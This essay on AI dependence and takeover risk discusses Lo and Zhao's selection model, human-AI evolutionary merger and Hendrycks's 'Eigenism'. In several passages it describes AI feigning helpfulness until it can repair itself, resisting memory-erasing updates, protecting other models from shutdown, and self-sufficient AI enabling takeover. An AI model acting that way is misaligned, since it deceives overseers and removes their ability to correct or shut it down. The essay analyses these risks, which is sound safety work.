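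Suppose every patient in a hospital has to pass through ten departments, each of which can handle 100 people a day. If AI lets nine of the departments handle 1,000, the hospital can still treat only 100. But if an attacker cuts one department's capacity to ten, the hospital can treat only ten. An attacker therefore needs to damage only one department to harm the hospital, whereas improving it requires strengthening all ten.

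AI could therefore become dangerous before it has automated most of the economy. Jones gives the examples of someone using a system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The laboratory example is especially worrying for a civilisation that relies on people and machines to back each other up. An accident may harm only one of them, but an attacker can choose a target that harms both, such as a laboratory where a cyberattack could release a disease.

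This argument depends on the damaged link having no substitute. A hospital whose laboratory could process urgent tests by hand would suffer much less from an attack on the laboratory's software. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. But they must protect all the important links, including the old and neglected ones, and repairs to physical equipment take longer than repairs to code. The examples of weak links in Jones's slides include supply chains during the Covid-19 pandemic and the Dutch company ASML's machines for making advanced chips.

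### Keeping a fallback, and what it costs

Hospitals can maintain their staff's skills by making them do some of the work without AI. For the same reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often. Working without AI can harm patients, though. If a hospital did 1,000 of its 10,000 yearly colonoscopies without AI, and the difference found in the 44 trials held there, doctors would miss adenomas in about 80 patients that they would have found with AI. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid most of that harm, but it would not train doctors to move the camera.

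Drills can show whether a fallback works. A hospital could switch off its AI for a day without warning and see how many patients the staff could treat. That wouldn't prepare staff for an AI that keeps running but gives bad advice. For that, the hospital would have to plant errors in a simulator and see whether anyone noticed. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) finds that remedies for one problem often worsen another. For example, detailed explanations of an AI's advice can overload people and make them more likely to accept it.

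Using different suppliers reduces the chance that one fault will stop everything. In the earlier example, lowering the shared part of each side's risk from a fifth to a twentieth, while leaving its total risk at 0.1, cuts the probability of collapse from 0.026 to 0.014. To get this protection, a hospital would have to pay for two AI systems, train its staff to use both and accept that one might be worse. It might also get less variety than it expected, because rival AI systems could depend on the same factories. Google designs its own AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips for most designers. Building a second set of factories elsewhere would be expensive, partly because the expertise is hard to transfer.

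Governments should be more cautious about preparing machines to carry on without humans. AI that could run power stations and chip factories alone could keep them running through a pandemic, but Cotra points out that a misaligned AI would need the same self-sufficiency to kill everyone without destroying itself. She wants researchers to track how many people AI still needs, because once that number fell to a few thousand, coerced workers or willing helpers might be enough for a takeover. Training more people to run essential services would protect against a pandemic without that danger, though it would cost more in wages.

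Jones's calculations suggest that heavy spending could be worthwhile. If avoiding one death is worth $10 million, a figure close to those American regulators use, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If drills, spare transformers and varied suppliers removed only a tenth of that risk over 20 years, they would be worth $500 per person a year, or about $170 billion a year for the United States. A hospital would bear the full cost of its own share while everyone benefited, so it would probably do too little unless the government helped to pay or required its competitors to do the same.

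## Would dependence on humans keep AI on their side?

AI cannot yet keep its power stations and chip factories running without people. Samuel Butler expected this kind of dependence to make machines treat people kindly, and compared it with people's dependence on the lower animals. But depending on animals doesn't always lead people to treat them well. People raise tens of billions of chickens a year for food, many in crowded sheds.

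Butler's conjecture could come true through reasoning or through natural selection. An AI system might work out that it needs people and look after them for that reason. Or AI systems that happen to benefit people might become more common because people copy and repair them more often, even if no system thinks about its own survival. Lo and Zhao tested the selection argument with a mathematical model.

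### Why needing people is not enough

Suppose ten AI models depend on the same electricity grid, and one of them uses a tenth of its resources to keep the grid's engineers healthy. All ten benefit, but the other nine grow faster because they don't give up any resources. The helpful model becomes rarer even though every model needs the engineers.

In biology, depending on another organism does not always prevent harm to it. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes cancers that spread from one animal to another and evolve as separate lineages. One of them, a facial tumour of Tasmanian devils, cannot live without devils, yet it usually kills the animals it infects.

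Selection favours helping only if the helper gains something its rivals don't. Lo and Zhao argue that repairs could provide this advantage if people preferred to repair the systems that had helped them.

### Helping as insurance

In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage is a family of AI copies that share weights and a training method. The model runs in cycles of training and deployment, each lasting between three months and a year. In a normal cycle, a copy earns resources, such as revenue, that pay for more copies. It can spend everything on multiplying or spend a fraction c on a service to people. Lo and Zhao call this service "aligned" behaviour, whatever the copy's intentions.

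Each cycle also has a probability p of a shared failure, such as a fault in the weights or the loss of a power supply, that disables every copy in the lineage. People then restore some of the copies, choosing a helpful one with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. If s is 1, they never make a mistake, and if it is 0.5, they do no better than choosing at random.

Suppose a shared failure happens in one cycle in 20 (p = 0.05), helping uses 10% of a copy's resources (c = 0.10), people judge perfectly and no copy can recover by itself. A selfish copy becomes 2 copies in a normal cycle and a helpful one becomes 1.8. The table follows five lineages, each starting at size 1, through 19 normal cycles and one failure.

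| Share of copies that help | Growth in a normal cycle | Share restored after the failure | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2.00 | None | 0 |
| 25% | × 1.95 | 25% | 81,000 |
| 50% | × 1.90 | 50% | 99,000 |
| 75% | × 1.85 | 75% | 89,000 |
| All | × 1.80 | All | 71,000 |

The lineage that never helps grows fastest in normal cycles, but the failure wipes it out. The lineage that always helps survives the failure intact but grows too slowly the rest of the time. The half-and-half lineage does best and would outnumber the others after many cycles. Helping works like insurance, because it slows the lineage's growth in every normal cycle but protects the lineage when all its copies fail together.

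### How accurate people must be, and how dependent AI must stay

When repairs are the only reward for helping, selection favours this share of helpful behaviour:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

Here h_H is people's capacity to restore copies after a failure, and h_A is the lineage's capacity to restore itself. The formula applies when s is above 0.5. A result below 0 means no copies help, and a result above 1 means all of them do.

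p/c is the value of the insurance, which is highest when failures are common and helping requires little sacrifice. The formula subtracts one loss for the selfish copies that people restore by mistake and another for the copies that the lineage can restore without people's help. In the example, p/c is 0.5 and both losses are zero. If s were 0.9 and the lineage could restore a fifth as many copies as people could, f would be 0.5 − 0.12 − 0.24, or about 0.14.

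Either loss can eliminate helping. In the example, selection favours no helping if people's accuracy is below 74%, even when the AI cannot repair itself. It also favours no helping once the lineage's capacity to restore itself reaches 53% of people's, even if people's accuracy is perfect. Making AI more reliable weakens its incentive to help. If failures happened only once in 50 cycles, these limits would tighten to 86% and 20%.

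These figures assume that each copy behaves independently, so some can help while others don't. But copies of one model may well all behave the same way. Lo and Zhao show that such a lineage does best by either always helping or never helping, and that the conditions for helping are stricter than when copies behave independently.

| Limit in the example | Copies behave independently | Copies all behave alike |
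|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy that sustains helping, if AI cannot repair itself | 74% | 88% |
| Most self-repair that allows helping, if people judge perfectly | 53% of people's capacity | 16% of people's capacity |

AI lineages could cross the self-repair limit by putting resources into spare power supplies and repair robots. Suppose a copy secures one rescue by using 10% of its resources to help people. Once the same resources would secure more than one rescue through self-repair, selection favours lineages that stop helping altogether. The change is abrupt because lineages gain nothing by continuing to put resources into the less effective form of protection.

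A growing AI population could also cross the limit without any new technology. If the number of data centres grows from a thousand to a million while the number of technicians stays at a thousand, each lineage gets less human help and relies more on whatever self-repair it has. This doesn't apply to repairs such as software patches, which people can copy to every machine with almost no extra work.

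People could also reward helpful systems in normal times by giving them more data, chips or money. In the example, if people could identify helpful copies perfectly, a reward worth 10% of a copy's resources would make up for what it loses by helping. If they were right 90% of the time, the reward would have to be 12.5%, because some rewards would go to selfish copies. Above that level, selection favours helping by every copy, with or without disasters. This is probably the model's most useful result, since companies and governments already decide which AI systems get money and computing power.

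### Who would do the checking?

Someone has to find out which systems are helpful, and this work has the same problem as emergency drills. A hospital that paid investigators to check its AI supplier would bear the whole cost while every hospital benefited, so each would prefer to leave the work to the others. Economists call such a shared benefit a public good.

In the model, if everyone shares the benefit equally, people who check become less common until nobody checks. If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but only once enough people already do it. In the example, some people judge AI perfectly while everyone else restores copies at random. If fewer than 49% of people judge AI perfectly, selection favours AI that doesn't help, so those people gain nothing from their care.

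Lo and Zhao treat carefulness as an inherited trait that spreads over human generations. This is one of the least realistic parts of the model, because institutions decide who checks AI, and they can change their rules within a year. A government can tax every hospital to pay for the investigators, but the problem is harder to solve between countries because they can't tax one another.

Lo and Zhao apply similar reasoning to people's ability to manage without AI. Suppose keeping that ability reduces reproduction by 30% in normal times, and AI fails badly in one human generation in ten. Selection then favours keeping it only a third of the time (0.1/0.3). As AI failures become rarer, this share falls towards zero, and people lose the ability both to restrict AI and to replace it.

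People can currently refuse to deploy systems that behave badly, which gives them a more direct kind of control. Lo and Zhao find that moderate penalties can favour systems that genuinely help. But because tests are imperfect, very harsh penalties can favour systems that only appear helpful or escape control.

Good behaviour may also fade after control ends. If helping puts systems at a 5% disadvantage in each AI cycle and people no longer distinguish helpful systems from selfish ones, the ratio of fully helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 cycles, or about one human generation. Where people still partly reward helping, the decline can be slow enough to mislead them. In three sets of simulations, at least 87% of AI behaviour was still helpful on average during the first human generation after control ended, although selection would eventually reduce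 that share to between 20% and 48%.

### Some help, but too little

Selection can favour some helping but not enough for people to survive. Suppose a selfish copy does people as much harm as a helpful copy does them good. Once AI is abundant enough to outweigh every other influence on human numbers, people need more than half of its behaviour to be helpful. In the example, selection favours exactly half when people judge perfectly, so any mistakes would push the share below half. If AI could also outgrow people without their repairs, the human population would eventually fall to zero, even though AI was still doing a great deal of good.

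In this model, an AI population that could never recover from failures without people would not drive them to extinction. As the number of people fell, they would repair less, and the next failures would shrink the AI population. The smaller AI population would do less harm, so the human population could recover, and the cycle might repeat.

Even a little self-repair removes the protection. An AI population that doubles in each of 19 normal cycles grows about 524,000-fold. If three copies in a million then survive a shared failure without human help, the population is still larger than when it began. But the model assumes that AI can double in a normal cycle however few people there are. Real AI needs people to run power stations and make chips in every cycle, so it depends on them much more than the model assumes, at least for now.

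Luck can matter too. Lo and Zhao simulated a world in which a larger human population could restore more AI. In one run, AI suffered five failures during the first human generation, which slowed its growth, and people flourished. In another, with the same starting conditions but only one early failure, AI grew too quickly and the human population declined towards zero. AI became helpful enough to secure human growth within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs.

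Lo and Zhao tested how demanding the conditions are by drawing 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration. With no self-repair and no normal-time rewards, selection favoured enough helping in only 2.4% of the combinations. A reward worth a fifth of a copy's resources raised this to 36.4%. In a separate test without rewards, AI that could repair itself a tenth as well as people had no incentive to help in 95% of the combinations. Nobody knows how often a failure would disable a whole lineage, and a much more favourable set of ranges raised the 2.4% to 99.7%, so these percentages are not forecasts. The comparisons are more informative, and in them rewards made selection much more likely to favour enough helping, while self-repair greatly reduced the incentive to help.

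People who do well in the model might not have good lives. The model measures human success by population growth, so a growing population with no say over its future would count as a success, as chickens would by Butler's comparison.

### When two lineages become one

In Lo and Zhao's model, people and AI remain separate populations. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg consider whether people and AI could become a single evolutionary individual. Their proposal, summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), gives a more exact meaning to the "major transition" that Phoenix predicted in his TED talk.

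A human and an AI can form an evolutionary individual only if the pair reproduces as a unit. Pairs must differ from one another, produce new pairs that resemble them, and leave different numbers of descendants depending on their traits, so that selection can act on the whole pair. According to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, once a transition is complete, the formerly independent parts can replicate only within the larger whole.

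Rainey describes three ways AI might become involved in human evolution. In one, it becomes a lasting part of people's surroundings without reproducing. For example, a matchmaking program that everyone used could affect who had children with whom, and so change which genes spread. But it wouldn't produce a new kind of individual, because everyone would share one program and no pair would pass its own version on to its children. Language and tools have also changed human evolution without merging with people in this sense. It would be a borderline case if institutions allowed people to have children only together with a particular AI system.

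Alternatively, AI lineages that reproduced by themselves could form partnerships with people. Cooperation might benefit both sides, but each would still have its own interests, so they would need ways to punish cheating or choose better partners. Lo and Zhao's model of this kind of partnership shows how the incentives to cooperate could decay.

Inheritance is the clearest way for humans and AI to become a new kind of evolutionary individual. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, points out that this would require only copying algorithms from the parents' devices to their child's, without any implants. Suppose some families' assistants gave much better medical advice, so that more of their children survived. Those children would inherit the assistants along with their parents' genes, and selection would favour particular combinations of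 assistants and genes.

This would probably be slow. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, while AI models are out of date within a year or two. Parents might pass on an assistant's knowledge of the family, but they would be unlikely to want to pass on the old model.

Businesses could go through a similar process much faster. Firms compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests they could if an AI system held a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods. Its owners could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit staff and run a firm much like the original. Competition would then favour the combinations of AI and staff that produced the most successful copies, and people would keep their jobs as long as they followed the system's routines.

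Rainey sets out conditions but does not predict that any of this will happen, as the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) makes clear. A new evolutionary individual might not have a single mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what further organisation a human–AI combination would need to have one. People could therefore lose their evolutionary independence without gaining the shared thoughts that advocates of merger hope for.

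### What the absorbed partner loses

The origin of complex cells is a useful precedent. An ancient microbe called an archaeon joined with a bacterium when one engulfed the other. The two then replicated together, so selection acted on them as a unit (Rainey, 2023). The archaeon's descendants became the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the bacterium's became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

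In one sense, mitochondria have been successful, since nearly all animal and plant cells contain them. But they cannot live outside the cell, and they have lost most of their genes. A human mitochondrion has 37, while free-living bacteria typically have thousands. The nucleus also controls much of how mitochondria reproduce.

Rainey and Hochberg suggest that in a merged human–AI individual, people might provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the information centre. People would then resemble the mitochondria. Rainey warns that having created AI would not protect them, because selection acting on the whole does not depend on which part came first. Such selection also doesn't protect every part, as when the human body routinely destroys cells it no longer needs.

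Hochberg is less worried. He points out that many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. But people, unlike mitochondria, have plans for their lives that a loss of autonomy could frustrate. If AI decided what work people did and when they had children, the arrangement could be stable and still be an existential catastrophe. It would also be hard to reverse once neither side could survive alone. Rainey and Hochberg don't think that outcome is inevitable. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), they want researchers to study past transitions so that people can steer this one and keep their ability to make choices.

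### Would an AI that could plan have any use for people?

An AI that can plan could change the conditions that selection depends on. It might notice that people reward helpful systems, help people until it could repair itself, and then stop. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves out such strategies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more broadly in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that happy, healthy, free people are not the most efficient means to almost any goal. People would slow down a superintelligence that was building a power station or designing an experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who disagree often start from an outcome they would like, then invent reasons why an AI might want it too. If they started from the AI's goals instead, they would have to show that keeping people was the best way to achieve at least one of those goals.

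This is a strong objection to Butler, because it implies that an AI that was kind to humans only because it needed them would stop being kind once it no longer needed them. Even while it still needed human workers, it might keep them alive but not free, like the caretakers in A. Nobody's essay.

The objection doesn't apply to an AI that valued people for their own sake. Few people choose friends for being the most efficient means to something else. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could have a vast number of other goals, and that human flourishing would be the best way to achieve very few of them. But the number of possible goals does not show how likely each one is. Developers try to train AI to care about people, which should make that goal far more likely than one picked at random. They may not succeed, though, and an AI that needed people would not necessarily care about them.

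### Giving an AI a stake in particular people

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks proposes a way to make people matter to an AI even after it has stopped needing their work. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, argues that an AI's sense of self could extend to the people with whom it has shared a long history. Looking after them would then be part of looking after itself. Under his theory, an AI tries to maximise

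S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

For each being i, w(i) is its wellbeing and c(i) is its connectedness to the AI, which is the fraction of the AI's identity, including memories, values and shared projects, that the being carries. A completely selfish AI would set c to 1 for itself and 0 for everyone else, while an impartial one would set it to 1 for everyone.

When several beings share the same piece of the AI's identity, they divide the credit for it. Suppose memories of working with a certain radiologist make up 40% of a hospital assistant's identity, and only the two of them have those memories. Each gets half the credit, so her connectedness to the assistant is at least 0.2. If the hospital then copies the memories to 998 other assistants, they add only 0.0004 to her connectedness. Hendrycks therefore thinks it is dangerous for one general model to serve hundreds of millions of people, since it would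 lose almost none of its identity if any one of them died. He regards private memories and long relationships with individual people as safety features.

Hendrycks also expects these bonds to protect humanity as a whole. If many AI systems had close human partners, an attack on humanity would threaten part of each system's identity, so the systems would have a reason to unite against it. An AI that abandoned weaker partners would also look untrustworthy to other AI systems, all of which would eventually become outdated too. But people without AI partners would depend on the goodwill of systems that had no particular tie to them.

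The formula might not protect even the radiologist. Suppose her wellbeing is 5, the assistant's is 8, and the assistant has stored every memory they share. While she is alive, those memories contribute 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.6 to the assistant's total. If she dies, only the assistant holds them, and they contribute 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. By this measure her death benefits the assistant, unless it suffers from losing her or she would have added something new to their shared history. Hendrycks acknowledges that connectedness alone does not capture how bad it is to lose someone, and he suggests adjusting the formula for people whom nobody could replace. Without such an adjustment, an AI that recorded everything about its partner might have little reason to keep her.

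A strong bond could also make an AI harder to correct. Hendrycks expects such an AI to accept the loss of spare copies but to resist an update that erased its memories or transformed its character. Developers might need to make that kind of change if they found that the AI was dangerous.

Hendrycks predicts that capable AI systems will naturally come to care about the wellbeing of those connected to them. As early evidence, he cites research in which models developed more coherent preferences and acted to protect similar models from being shut down. These findings support the idea that AI can be loyal, but they show models protecting other AI, not humans.

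Hendrycks also argues that selection can favour agents that help those connected to them over both pure egoists and agents that help everyone, much as animals that help their relatives can spread their genes. Lo and Zhao's results suggest that, because caring for a person uses resources, loyal assistants would need to gain something from that person that disloyal ones did not. People could provide this benefit by keeping and recommending assistants that had treated them well, but only while people still decided which assistants survived.
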